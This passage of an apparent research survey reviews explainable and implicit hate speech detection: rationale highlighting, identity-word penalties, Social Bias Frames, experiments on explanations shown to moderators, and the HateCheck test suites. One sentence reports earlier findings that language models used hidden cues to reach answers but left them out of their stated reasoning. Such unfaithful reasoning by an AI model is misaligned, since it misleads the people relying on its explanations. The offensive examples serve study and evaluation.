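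Mathew and colleagues' best classifier, BERT trained with highlights, matched people's highlights less closely than both the weaker BiRNN and BERT trained without highlights. Muscato and colleagues rebuilt the later methods and also found that better classification did not always bring a closer match. On a Portuguese dataset, the version with the highest macro F1 (0.918) had an IoU F1, which measures overlap with people's highlights, of 0.347, while a version with a macro F1 of 0.906 reached 0.716.

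The words highlighted by Eilertsen and colleagues' model match people's highlights far better than the other models' do, but its decisions don't depend on those words more than ordinary BERT's do. Removing them lowered its confidence by 0.417, compared with 0.447 for BERT. When the researchers increased the weight of the attention term from 0 to 100, IoU F1 rose from 0.019 to 0.572 while macro F1 hardly changed. The model seems to have learned to highlight the right words without changing much about how it classifies posts. On the bias measures, it was better than BERT with highlights at spotting abuse that mentions a group (0.835 against 0.763) but worse at telling abusive and normal posts about the same group apart (0.714 against 0.807).

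They also argue that wrong labels lower the scores. After they removed 335 test posts with doubtful labels, about a sixth of the test set, the model's macro F1 rose from 0.682 to 0.796. But they found these posts by studying the model's predictions, and dropping posts where the model and the label disagree is bound to raise the score.

The method that produces the highlights can also cause a low plausibility score. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) notes that different methods often pick different words for the same model and text, and finds that some systematically favour certain words or positions. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026), attention weights on HateXplain matched people's highlights best, but on posts that mixed Hindi and English, LIME did better. LIME removes words from a text and records how the prediction changes.

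### Penalising reliance on group names

Word-level explanations can also show developers what a model should stop doing. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, trained BERT on 24,353 Gab posts and used such explanations to reduce its overreaction to group names. To measure a word's importance, φ, their program hides the word and records how far the hate score falls, averaged over different neighbouring words supplied by a language model. They then added a penalty to the loss:

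L = L(label) + α Σ φ(w)²

The sum covers whichever of 25 identity words, such as "Muslim" and "black", occur in the post. Because importance is squared, a word with an importance of 0.5 adds 25 times as much to the loss as one with 0.1. The model can still use an identity word together with its context, because φ measures only what the word contributes regardless of the words around it.

The researchers tested for false alarms on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained these words. They assumed that none were hateful, apart from quotations:

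| Version of BERT | F1 on Gab | Recall on Gab | Articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 66.8 | 22.2% |
| Identity words deleted | 63.4 | 60.1 | 10.2% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 16.8% |
| Penalty, α = 1.0 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 9.9% |

Deleting the words also cut false alarms, but the model then missed more hate speech. The stronger penalty cut false alarms as much without lowering recall. The differences in F1 are small compared with the variation between training runs, so the evidence is stronger for fewer false alarms than for better detection.

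On posts from Stormfront, where few hateful posts contain swearing, the penalty also reduced false alarms, but recall stayed at about 54%. Teaching a model to ignore a misleading word doesn't teach it to infer hostility that a post leaves unstated. Kennedy and colleagues cite a post that reported Donald Trump's vulgar insult to Haiti, El Salvador and Africa, then added that he had simply told the truth. A reader has to connect the two sentences to see the hostility.

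Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, replace a word's single importance score with two. Necessity measures whether the prediction depends on the word, and sufficiency measures whether the word is enough to produce the prediction in other contexts. They found that different necessity and sufficiency values for group names were associated with different kinds of false alarm. For instance, if "Muslim" alone is enough to trigger a flag, the model will flag a notice about a Muslim charity's bake sale.

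### Highlights on implicit posts

Mathew and colleagues used word lists to find their posts, so most of the abusive ones contain an obvious word to highlight. *Why Is It Hate Speech?* reports that people's highlights tend to fall on specific abusive words, and that BERT trained on the highlights misclassified some implicit posts.

*ParsHate* tested whether a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 could find the hateful part of each Persian tweet, which annotators had marked. On a scale of 0 to 100, the model's word-level F1 was 58 on explicit hate and 14 on implicit hate. In 80% of its failures on implicit tweets, the model marked nothing. In another 12%, it marked the wrong words, typically a name or an emotional word instead of the device that conveyed the hostility. The same model had classified 83% of implicit hate as harmless, so most of the failure came from not recognizing the tweets as hateful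 in the first place.

Eilertsen and colleagues say their method detects subtle hate better, but support this with a few examples. One compares letting refugees into a country to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. Their model moved its attention to the metaphor, as the annotators had, and its probability of hate speech rose from 7% to 39%. It still gave "offensive" a probability of 60%, so it mislabeled the post, as ordinary BERT had.

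In another example, the writer tells someone to go back to where they came from, then adds "I don't hate all immigrants". Ordinary BERT put the most weight on "you", "go" and "back". Eilertsen and colleagues' model put the most on "hate" and "all", which they count as an improvement because annotators had chosen those words. But the hostility is in the order to leave, and "I don't hate" is a denial, so copying the annotators' highlights shifted the model's weight away from the hostile part of the post.

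Even perfect highlights would not work well for implicit hate. In the remark about the sheds that "started getting emptied the month that family moved in", an annotator might mark "funny how" and "that family", which contain no accusation on their own. A model that interpreted the remark correctly would therefore score poorly on sufficiency, because the accusation depends on how the parts of the sentence combine.

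### Highlights from language models

Paying people to highlight words is expensive, so some researchers have used language models instead. Nirmal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpretable Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Model-extracted Rationales*, had GPT-3.5 list the rationales, derogatory language and swear words in each post. Their classifier combined a vector for this list with a HateBERT vector for the post.

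On the Latent Hatred corpus, Nirmal and colleagues' system was 78% accurate, the same as HateBERT without the list. GPT-3.5 on its own reached 65.7%, barely better than the 65.2% that a program would get by never flagging anything. The classifier receives the whole post as well as the list and can ignore the list, so their claim that the system is faithful by design is unconvincing.

In *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026) instead had two experts highlight the words in 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments that expressed a moral judgement, for example about harm, fairness or loyalty. They reasoned that slurs differ between languages but moral complaints recur. Training a Portuguese version of BERT on these highlights raised IoU F1 from 0.76 to 0.84, but macro F1 only from 0.903 to 0.911. They also report a large lead in plausibility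 over Eilertsen and colleagues' method, but the two studies compared their models with different human highlights, so the lead may only mean that moral highlights are easier to match.

When Vargas and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for moral highlights, the models marked about two words per comment, while people marked about five. The overlap with people's choices was 0.11. The models tended to choose relevant words but leave out much of the passage.

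The collection includes 235 offensive comments that rely on irony, sarcasm or cultural knowledge. One, in rough translation, says that nobody would be left if someone threw a work permit, apparently at a crowd the writer considers lazy, though no word in the comment means "lazy". Vargas and colleagues report that Llama classified such comments correctly only when the prompt asked about moral values, but they show only four examples. Many of the comments attack politicians or their supporters, so they are not hate speech in the narrower sense.

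Language models can also explain their answers in sentences, which raises the same question of faithfulness. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models used hidden cues to reach an answer but left them out of their stated reasoning. *HateXScore* (2026) concludes from case studies that a correct label doesn't guarantee a complete explanation. *X-MuTeST* (2026) merges the words that mattered to a classifier with words chosen by Llama 3.1. The merged list may be more useful to a reader, but Llama's additions aren't evidence of how the classifier decided.

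### Marking the target

Another approach is to mark only the words that refer to the group under attack. Jafari, Allan and Sarwar (2024), in *Target Span Detection for Implicit Harmful Content*, illustrate the task with a deliberately mild post that says songwriters don't belong and calls for the removal of the "piano brains". A program should mark both "songwriters" and "piano brains", since the second phrase refers to the same people indirectly.

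Jafari and colleagues had three members of their team mark the targets in 50 posts, then tested several language models against the combined answers. GPT-3.5 scored 70.2 out of 100. The three people scored 71.0, 62.3 and 52.0 against the same combined answers, which included their own. GPT-3.5 then marked about 57,000 posts from the Latent Hatred corpus, Social Bias Frames and DynaHate. The resulting dataset contains about 19,000 different targets, compared with about 1,000 group names in two of the original datasets, but these targets are phrases, and many phrases can refer to one group.

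A classifier trained on the machine-marked Latent Hatred posts reached an F1 of 71.7 on other posts from that corpus. On a separate collection marked by people, which is a better test, classifiers trained on the machine's marks scored between 48 and 51, and one trained on people's marks scored 52. The machine's marks are therefore nearly as useful for training as people's, but classifiers trained on either still make many errors. They often failed when a post replaced the group's name with an indirect description, such as "conservatory graduates" for songwriters.

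*Implicit Hate Target Span Identification in Zero- and Few-Shot Settings* (Boudraa, Favre and Urena, 2025) found that small models can identify the words that name a target of implicit hate. A model with 125 million parameters scored 72.2 on Latent Hatred, and one nearly three times as large scored 72.5. A GPT model supplied the test's correct answers, so the scores measure agreement with that model. This matters because the marked targets can be wrong. The study's own illustration marks both "immigrants" and "jobs" as targets in the claim that immigrants are taking all the jobs, although the claim doesn't attack jobs. The models also mistook political statements for hate, and often flagged the sentence "Non-binary is a concept for progressive people".

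Finding the target would help a moderator with the remark about the sheds, because "that family" is in the text, but the accusation of theft is only implied. *Chain of Explanation* (2022) accepts word highlights as a reliable explanation for explicit hate but uses written explanations for implicit hate. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) explains that researchers have replaced highlights with written statements of what a post implies because the evidence is not always in its exact words.

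## Writing out what is implied: Social Bias Frames

The sentence "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" contains no insult, but most listeners would take it to mean that women are less qualified. In *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) paid people to write down such implied meanings. For each offensive post about a group, annotators named the group and stated in plain words what the post implied about it.

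### Seven questions about a post

Crowd workers answered up to seven questions. The right-hand column shows how one of them might have answered for the remark about hiring:

| Question | Possible answers | Hiring remark |
|---|---|---|
| Could the post offend anyone? | Yes, maybe, no | Yes |
| Did the writer mean to offend? | Yes, probably, probably not, no | Probably not |
| Is it lewd? | Yes, maybe, no | No |
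| Does it concern a group or only an individual? | Group, individual | Group |
| Which group? | Free text, with suggestions | Women |
| What does it imply about the group? | Free text, in a simple pattern such as "women are ..." | Women are less qualified |
| Does the writer seem to belong to the group? | Yes, maybe, no | Maybe |

Workers saw the question about groups only if they thought the post might offend someone. Because offence and intent were separate questions, workers could call a remark offensive without accusing the writer of malice. The last question was meant to identify reclaimed slurs and self-mocking jokes.

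Highlighting words would not show why this sentence is offensive, just as it would not for the remark about the sheds. "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more quickly" contains the phrase that an annotator would probably mark, but it insults nobody. The original is offensive because it implies that a firm can hire more women only by accepting weaker candidates.

### A corpus with many jokes

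Sap and colleagues collected 44,671 English posts. About 16,700 are tweets from older datasets, including the one that Davidson and colleagues built with Hatebase. Another 12,000 come from Gab, Stormfront and Reddit forums for incels and men's rights activists. The remaining 16,000 are also from Reddit, mostly from three forums for offensive jokes.

The joke forums supplied 13,934 posts, or 31% of the corpus, presumably the same joke questions that ElSherief and colleagues counted. Much of a model's training on this corpus therefore uses one format that is much less common in ordinary arguments about immigration or hiring.

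The workers wrote roughly 32,000 different implications about 1,414 groups. Three workers judged each post. All the workers lived in the United States or Canada, and 82% were white.

### Scoring a sentence that has no single right answer

Sap and colleagues fine-tuned GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI language models, to fill in the frames. They joined each post and its answers into one string of text and trained the model to predict each next word. During testing, the model received only the post and generated the rest.

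GPT-2 was fairly good at the fixed-choice questions, with F1 scores out of 100 of 78.8 for whether a post was offensive and 69.9 for whether it targeted a group. But on the test posts, it never identified a writer as a member of the targeted group.

Researchers can't use F1 in the same way for free text, because a correct answer can take many forms. Sap and colleagues compared the model's wording with the workers' wording using two standard scores:

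- **BLEU** measures how many of the words and short phrases in the model's text also occur in a person's answer.
- **ROUGE-L** finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and compares its length with theirs.

GPT-2 scored 77.0 on BLEU and 71.3 on ROUGE-L for the name of the group, but only 52.2 and 46.5 for the implied statement.

Both scores can badly misjudge a paraphrase. Suppose a worker wrote "women are less qualified", and two models produced these invented answers:

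| Model's answer | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "female applicants lack the necessary skills" | 0 | 0 |
| "women are more qualified" | 50 | 75 |

The first answer is right but shares no words with the worker's. The second says the opposite but shares three words out of four. (BLEU here counts single words and pairs, as Sap and colleagues did. Three of the four words match and one of the three pairs does, and the score is the square root of 3/4 × 1/3.)

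Sap and colleagues also read some of GPT-2's answers. GPT-2 did best when the implication repeated words from the post, and otherwise tended to write a generic stereotype about the group. In one joke, a Black pupil throws a paper ball at the trash and misses, and his teacher calls him a disgrace to his race. The annotators recognised the stereotype that Black people are good at basketball. GPT-2 wrote that Black people are trash, apparently because the post contained the word "trash".

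People can also rate the answers. For *Tox-BART* (2024), a system that generates implied stereotypes, raters scored each stereotype from 1 to 5. Their guidelines warned against accepting a statement about a group the post doesn't discuss.

### The same task on the Latent Hatred tweets

ElSherief and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on three quarters of the 6,346 implicitly hateful tweets in their expanded corpus, using the targets and implied statements that two annotators had written for each. These are its best results on an eighth of the tweets that it had not trained on:

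| | BLEU, average | BLEU, closer answer | ROUGE-L, average | ROUGE-L, closer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 61.3 | 83.9 | 59.6 | 81.8 |
| Implied statement | 58.9 | 75.3 | 48.3 | 65.9 |

The "average" columns compare GPT-2's text with both annotators' answers, and the "closer answer" columns use only the more similar one. The columns would match if the annotators had always written the same thing, so the gaps of 16 to 23 points mean that two people reading the same tweet often worded their answers quite differently.

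GPT-2 scored higher on targets than on implied statements, probably because a target is short and often appears in the tweet, while an implied statement is longer and usually doesn't.

ElSherief and colleagues argue that scoring by word overlap makes GPT-2's statements look worse than they are. For a tweet calling for a "white revolution", GPT-2 wrote that non-white people are inferior, and an annotator wrote that white people are superior to other races. Both statements express the same idea, and GPT-2 arguably chose the better target group, since the annotator named white people.

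Social Bias Frames is too generous to GPT-2 on another example, a tweet that wishes for a man with a gun and tells white people "they hate us". The annotator gave the target as non-white people and the implication as "non-whites hate whites". GPT-2 gave the target as white people and wrote that "white people are hated". The two implications are similar, but a moderator who relied on GPT-2's answer would think the tweet was an attack on white people.

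### Newer models and rumours

Recent work has used larger models to write out more than a stereotype. *HateMirage* (Kasu, Biradar and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,530 hateful comments that repeat debunked rumours, such as the claim that a country released COVID-19 on purpose. OpenAI's GPT-4, given fact-checking articles, wrote three short texts about each comment, covering its target, its intent and its "implication". Here "implication" means the effect the comment could have on society, such as deepening mistrust between communities. The intent field is closer to Sap and colleagues' implied statement.

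People wrote their own answers for 500 of the comments, and Kasu and colleagues compared GPT-4's with them. Besides ROUGE-L, they measured how similar the embeddings of the two texts were, so that a paraphrase could score well:

| | Similarity of embeddings | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Intent | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Effect on society | 0.58 | 0.20 |

For intent, the first score is twice the second, as one would expect if GPT-4 often made the same point in other words. But the embeddings of "women are less qualified" and "women are more qualified" would probably also be similar, though they make opposite claims. The low scores for effects on society are hard to interpret, because a rumour can have many plausible effects and two sensible people might name different ones.

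Kasu and colleagues then tested seven smaller open models against GPT-4's answers. The models' answers were often too vague to be useful. When one comment proposed calling the virus "kung-flu", a model described its intent as spreading "hateful and fake narratives about the flu", without mentioning Asian people. Kasu and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have scored well because they write like GPT-4. Some of the comments also attack only political parties or officials, which isn't hate speech in the narrower sense.

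A model's explanation can also contradict the label it assigns. *SMARTER* includes an example in which a Llama model labelled a post "Normal" after generating an explanation that the post demeaned gay people and met the definition of hate speech. In another, the model classified a joke that a border wall should keep out merpeople as a threat, even though its explanation described the joke as irony.

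### Explanations in front of moderators

ElSherief and colleagues proposed showing moderators implied statements to help them understand why software flagged a post. Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *BiasX* with 454 crowd workers, who each judged 30 posts from Sap and colleagues' corpus. One group of workers saw only the posts. Each of the others also saw either the name of the targeted group, a full explanation by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, or a full explanation by the researchers. For a harmless post that looked offensive, the explanation gave the reason it was harmless.

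On ten toxic posts chosen to be difficult, the researchers' explanations raised workers' accuracy by 7.2 percentage points and GPT-3.5's raised it by 2.4. GPT-3.5 had explained only six of the ten correctly. After reading its explanation that one toxic post was harmless, 39.8% of workers judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who had no explanation. Naming only the targeted group didn't help. It slowed workers by about four seconds a post, as much as a full explanation did, and more of them found the task demanding.

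Even with the researchers' explanations, workers were right about only 64.1% of the difficult toxic posts. Some of their errors may have been reasonable decisions, because the analysis counted choosing to leave a post up with a warning as a verdict of "not toxic". Zhang and colleagues had suggested that option for subtle stereotypes.

A model can argue for either verdict, and people tend to follow it. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, had GPT-3 argue that each of 100 tweets was hateful and also that it wasn't. They recruited 2,400 people to rate the tweets' hatefulness from 1 to 5:

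| Explanation shown | Tweets labelled not hateful | Tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Argument that the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Argument that it is not | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both | 3.14 | 3.97 |

Wang and colleagues say that the explanations led people to misjudge roughly 20% of tweets, but that figure probably overstates the effect. They counted a tweet as misjudged if the majority verdict of its three raters differed from that of three other people who had seen no explanation. They also chose the tweets so that the original annotators were split on half of them, so some verdicts would have changed even without explanations. The average ratings in the table are better evidence that one-sided arguments sway people.

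Showing both arguments kept the averages close to where they started, but it gave people more to read. The longest version averaged 173 words, and 69 of 300 raters didn't scroll to the end.

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit in a different task. They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts, including hate speech, and to choose the law each post broke. Some participants saw one suggested law with a reason. Others saw arguments for and against each candidate. When the AI's advice was wrong, 46% of those who saw one suggestion still chose the right law, compared with 74% of those who saw both sides. When the advice was right, the groups did about equally well (87% and 82%), but those who saw both sides took longer (a median of 236 seconds instead of 204). Seeing both sides didn't improve the reasons participants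 wrote in their reports.

Professional moderators may be harder to mislead. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, 25 Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 posts. Tagging the target and type of attack in a post made decisions 1.34 seconds (7.4%) faster without changing accuracy. A general description of the broken rule saved no time. Wrong explanations, attached to 10% of the posts, didn't measurably lower accuracy. But the tags were designed to be about 80% correct, while the best available model for producing them had an F1 of 53%. Tagging words also works better for "immigrants are parasites" than for the remark about hiring.

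Fluency is a poor sign that an explanation is correct. Eighteen people rated the explanations from Liartis and colleagues' system, and gave Claude's English ones 4.24 out of 5 for content and 4.66 for fluency. In Greek, where the system flagged more harmless posts, the content score fell to 3.35 but fluency was still 4.12. Explanations of mistaken flags tended to add irrelevant details, and some exaggerated how toxic the text was. A confident explanation could easily make a moderator more suspicious of a harmless post.

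### Asking the author to reconsider

ElSherief and colleagues also proposed showing people what their post implies before they publish it. In the closest large experiment, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (*Reconsidering Tweets*, 2021) studied 219,052 Twitter users. When a classifier rated a reply as offensive, half of the users saw a prompt inviting them to review it.

Users in the prompted half posted 6.4% fewer offensive replies over six weeks, while their total number of replies didn't fall. When a reply triggered a prompt, they sent it unchanged 69% of the time, cancelled it 9% of the time and edited it 22% of the time. In a sample of 100 edited replies, 37% had become less offensive and 60% were as offensive as before.

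This is good evidence for a simple way to reduce open abuse, but weaker evidence for ElSherief and colleagues' proposal, because the prompt didn't state what a reply implied. Katsaros and colleagues designed it for people who write in anger and may regret it. Someone who repeats a stereotype without thinking might also reconsider after reading its meaning in plain words. Someone who insinuates on purpose already knows the meaning, and such a prompt would only confirm that readers will understand it.

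### Reading a stereotype into a post

An annotator may write down a stereotype that the post doesn't imply. Suppose a company proposes dropping an entrance exam to recruit more women, and an employee who opposes the plan makes the remark about standards. The employee may just think the exam is useful. An annotator who sees only the sentence can't know about the plan, and will probably write "women are less qualified".

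Sap and colleagues' instructions made this more likely. Once workers had decided that a post might be offensive and was about a group, they had to write two to four stereotypes about that group, even if they could barely think of one.

The workers often disagreed even before they reached that step. They agreed 76% of the time on whether a post was offensive, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure much like kappa) of 0.51. The alpha was 0.46 for whether the writer meant to offend and 0.48 for whether the post concerned a group. Sap and colleagues' agreement figures don't cover the implied statements, which are harder to compare.

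Other research suggests that the disagreement follows patterns. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review, notes that annotators mainly disagree over whether a post is neutral or implicitly abusive. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) reports that inexperienced annotators who see a group as competent are more sensitive to hate speech against it and disagree less about it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, more liberal participants agreed with the researchers' labels more often than conservative ones did. Liberals could be better at spotting stereotypes, or they could share the researchers' view of what counts as one.

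*Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) accepts that people will disagree about implicit remarks but argues for labelling them as hate speech, partly because repeated jokes can reinforce racist attitudes. That is a good reason to include such remarks in a research corpus but a much weaker reason to remove one person's post, since the harm comes from repetition and the writer may not have intended the meaning the annotator wrote down.

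A written implication is at least easier to challenge than a bare label. If a platform marks the remark about standards as "offensive", the employee can only deny it. If the platform says the remark implies women are less qualified, the employee can point to the proposal about the exam, and a moderator can check whether the proposal existed.

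## Testing one weakness at a time: HateCheck

Two detectors can have the same macro F1 even if one misses most hate speech that contains no slur and the other flags anyone who mentions being Muslim. A platform needs to know which of these faults its detector has, and it can't learn that from a single score.

A good score on held-out posts can mislead as well. Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned one BERT model on Davidson and colleagues' Hatebase tweets and another on the tweets that Founta and colleagues had gathered with offensive search terms. Each model reached a macro F1 of about 70 out of 100 on held-out tweets from its own collection. Röttger and colleagues then ran both models on HateCheck, their set of 3,728 short sentences written to expose particular faults. The models classified 63.2% and 60.2% of the sentences correctly, less than the 68.8% that a program would get by labelling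 every sentence hateful.

### Building the sentences

The method comes from software engineering, where testers feed a program chosen inputs and check the outputs without looking at its code. Each functional test in HateCheck is a set of short sentences that checks one ability, such as recognising a threat. To decide which abilities to test, Röttger and colleagues read earlier research and interviewed 21 people who deal with online hate at 16 non-governmental organisations in Britain, the United States and Germany.

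They settled on 29 tests. Eighteen contain hateful sentences, and eleven contain harmless sentences that look like hateful ones. These invented pairs illustrate the idea:

| Hateful | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|
| "I hate immigrants." | "I hate this printer." |
| "Immigrants don't deserve respect." | "Immigrants don't deserve abuse." |
| "Immigrants are thieves." | "Anyone who says 'immigrants are thieves' should apologise." |
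| "You're just a [slur]." | "My sister and I are proud [slur]s." |

A detector that reacts to the word "hate", the word "immigrants" or the slur will get one side of a pair wrong.

Röttger and colleagues wrote most of the sentences as templates with a gap for a group's name. The template "[Group] belong in a zoo" gives seven sentences, one each for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Since nothing else changes, a tester can see whether a detector protects some groups better than others.

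The first version had 3,901 sentences. For 22 of them, fewer than four of the five annotators agreed with the intended label. Röttger and colleagues dropped those sentences and every other sentence made from the same templates, so that no group would end up with fewer cases than the rest. That left 2,563 hateful sentences and 1,165 non-hateful ones.

### What four detectors got wrong

Besides the two BERT models, Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective API and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation service. The table shows the percentage of sentences that each got right:

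| Test (number of sentences) | BERT, Hatebase tweets | BERT, Founta tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit derogation (140) | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs (81) | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Negated hate, harmless (133) | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | over 95 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate (173) | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate (141) | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
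| All hateful sentences (2,563) | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless sentences (1,165) | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

Perspective found the most hate of the four models but was the worst at recognising negated hate and counter-speech. It flagged 128 of the 133 sentences that negate a hateful statement, so it seems to have responded to the hostile words without accounting for the negation. It also flagged about five in six sentences that quote an insult in order to condemn it.

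The BERT models made similar mistakes and also treated groups unequally. The model trained on the Hatebase tweets misclassified sentences about women roughly twice as often as sentences about other groups. This is consistent with its training data, since the people who labelled those tweets tended to call sexist words offensive but not hateful. The other BERT model missed most of the hate aimed at disabled people. Perspective classified about 80% of sentences correctly for every group.

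SiftNinja labeled nearly every sentence harmless, missing more than nine in ten hateful ones, including all 140 in the implicit test. Of its 156 false alarms, 86 involved reclaimed slurs or harmless words that look like slurs, and 64 involved counter-speech. A filter that relied heavily on slurs would make much the same false alarms.

SiftNinja has the lowest accuracy of the four, at 33.2%. But a moderator at a forum for gay men might find it more useful to know that SiftNinja and Perspective would both flag most of the forum's reclaimed slurs.

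### A slur-only rule

It is easy to work out how a plain word list would do. Suppose that the list contains every slur in HateCheck, and that slurs occur only in the three tests devoted to them:

| Sentences | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hate expressed with a slur | 144 | 144 |
| Harmless words that look like slurs | 30 | 30 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 81 | 81 |
| All other hateful sentences | 2,419 | 0 |
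| All other harmless sentences | 1,054 | 0 |

The rule's precision is 0.56 (144 out of 255) and its recall is 0.06 (144 out of 2,563). Its accuracy is 32.1%, about the same as SiftNinja's, and its macro F1 is 0.28. It gets 90% of the harmless sentences right, more than any of the four real systems, because it flags very few sentences.

The rule gets every sentence right in 10 of the 29 tests and every sentence wrong in the other 19. No real detector's results split this cleanly, but the breakdown by test is far more useful to a developer than a macro F1 of 0.28.

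The published sentences don't quite fit the assumption, though, because slurs also appear in the tests of altered spelling, where Röttger and colleagues reused some of the slur templates. A list that looks for exact spellings would miss those, so the count of 144 applies only to that kind of list. A filter that first restores the normal spelling, as good word filters try to, would catch dozens more. Even if all 760 sentences in the five spelling tests contained a slur, which is far from true, the filter would catch 904 hateful sentences, or 35% of the hateful sentences in HateCheck. Any counter-speech that quotes a slur would add to its false alarms.

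The rule still catches none of the implicit derogation sentences, because they contain no slurs in any spelling.

### One test out of 29

Only one of HateCheck's tests covers implicit hate, and it contains 140 of the benchmark's 2,563 hateful sentences. A detector that failed all 140 and got everything else right would still have a macro F1 of about 0.96. A high overall score can therefore hide a complete failure on implicit hate, which is visible only in the results for individual tests.

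The 140 sentences are also an easy sort of implicit hate. All of them name the group. Some templates say that members of a group belong in a zoo, or that an insect's life is worth more than theirs. The reader only has to get from "zoo" to "animals", and doesn't need to know a stereotype, a code word or a news story. Some sentences hardly require even that step. One template, which says that a group should all be locked up in cages, is implicit only in that it contains no slur or swear word.

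The real tweets in the Latent Hatred corpus are much harder, and some never name the group they attack.

GPT-3.5's results support this. Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023), in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, gave the model HateCheck's definition of hate speech and asked for a yes or no on each sentence. It classified 97.1% of the implicit test sentences correctly. Nirmal and colleagues found it only 65.7% accurate on the Latent Hatred corpus. The two teams used different prompts, and some of the corpus labels are doubtful, but a 31-point gap is hard to explain unless the HateCheck sentences are much easier.

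Röttger and colleagues kept HateCheck simple because a functional test needs one right answer per sentence. Without one, nobody can say whether an apparent error is the detector's fault. They left out jokes, because the campaigners had disagreed about them, and sentences whose meaning depends on an earlier post or on who is speaking, because each case stands alone. The test is reliable, but it leaves out the hate speech that people disagree about, which includes much implicit hate.

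The HateCheck paper also acknowledges that failing a test reveals a weakness, but passing one shows only that a detector lacks that particular weakness. Perspective's score of 85% on the implicit test is therefore not evidence that it would have interpreted the Polish curtain correctly.

*GPT-HateCheck*, a later paper, describes HateCheck's sentences as often generic, with simple structures unlike those of real posts. It uses a language model to write more varied ones, and a second program checks that each new sentence fits the test it was written for. The new sentences exposed weaknesses that the original ones had missed.

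### The same tests in ten more languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Native speakers with experience of hate speech research adapted the English sentences instead of translating them word for word, and chose locally relevant target groups, such as lower-caste people in Hindi. The suite has 36,582 sentences. It leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. It therefore can't test whether a slur filter wrongly flags such words, which is one of the most common errors these filters make.

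Annotators disagreed more than they had in English. Language experts reviewed the disputed sentences and decided that most disagreements came from annotators not following the guidelines, so the team kept every sentence and published the individual labels.

To try out the suite, Röttger and colleagues trained a multilingual model on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. It did well on held-out Spanish tweets, with a macro F1 of 84.7 out of 100, but caught fewer than half of the Spanish test sentences that expressed hate with a slur. The results on implicit derogation ranged from 52.1% in Mandarin to 85.0% in Hindi. It would be odd if the model really understood insinuation best in Hindi, a language missing from its hate speech training data. Another test offers a more likely explanation. This table sets the three languages with the highest implicit scores beside the three with the lowest:

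| | Implicit derogation, % right | Harmless neutral statements naming a group, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 85.0 | 49.3 |
| Portuguese | 76.1 | 56.6 |
| Arabic | 75.2 | 44.3 |
| Italian | 62.1 | 83.6 |
| Polish | 55.7 | 88.6 |
| Mandarin | 52.1 | 80.0 |

Of the ten languages, the three in which the model did best on implicit hate are also the three in which it most often flagged neutral sentences that name a group, and the three in which it did worst are those in which it flagged such sentences least often. Every implicit sentence in the suite names a group, so a detector can pass the test by flagging any sentence that does. This probably explains much of the model's apparent skill with implicit hate. Perspective's 85.0% in English may be inflated in the same way, since Perspective also got fewer than half of the harmless sentences right.

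The model's weakness on implicit hate is clearest in Mandarin, where it caught 97.9% of the sentences that openly dehumanised a group but only 52.1% of those that did so by implication.

### Emojis, regional slang and reclaimed words

HatemojiCheck, built by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, applies the method to emojis. It has 3,930 English test cases, many with close variants that change one element, such as the group, the sentiment or the emoji itself. Das and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5 on these test cases. When emojis stood for both the group and the hostile word, the model caught 74.0% of the sentences, compared with 91.7% of matching sentences written out in words. HatemojiCheck mostly uses emojis that depict a group neutrally, unlike the monkey emojis that Meta's systems missed.

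Other suites add material for particular languages and regions. Das and colleagues report that HateCheckHIn adds six tests designed for Hindi. SEA-HateCheck covers Southeast Asian languages. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, report that detectors tested with SEA-HateCheck still failed in those languages, above all on slang and implicit hate.

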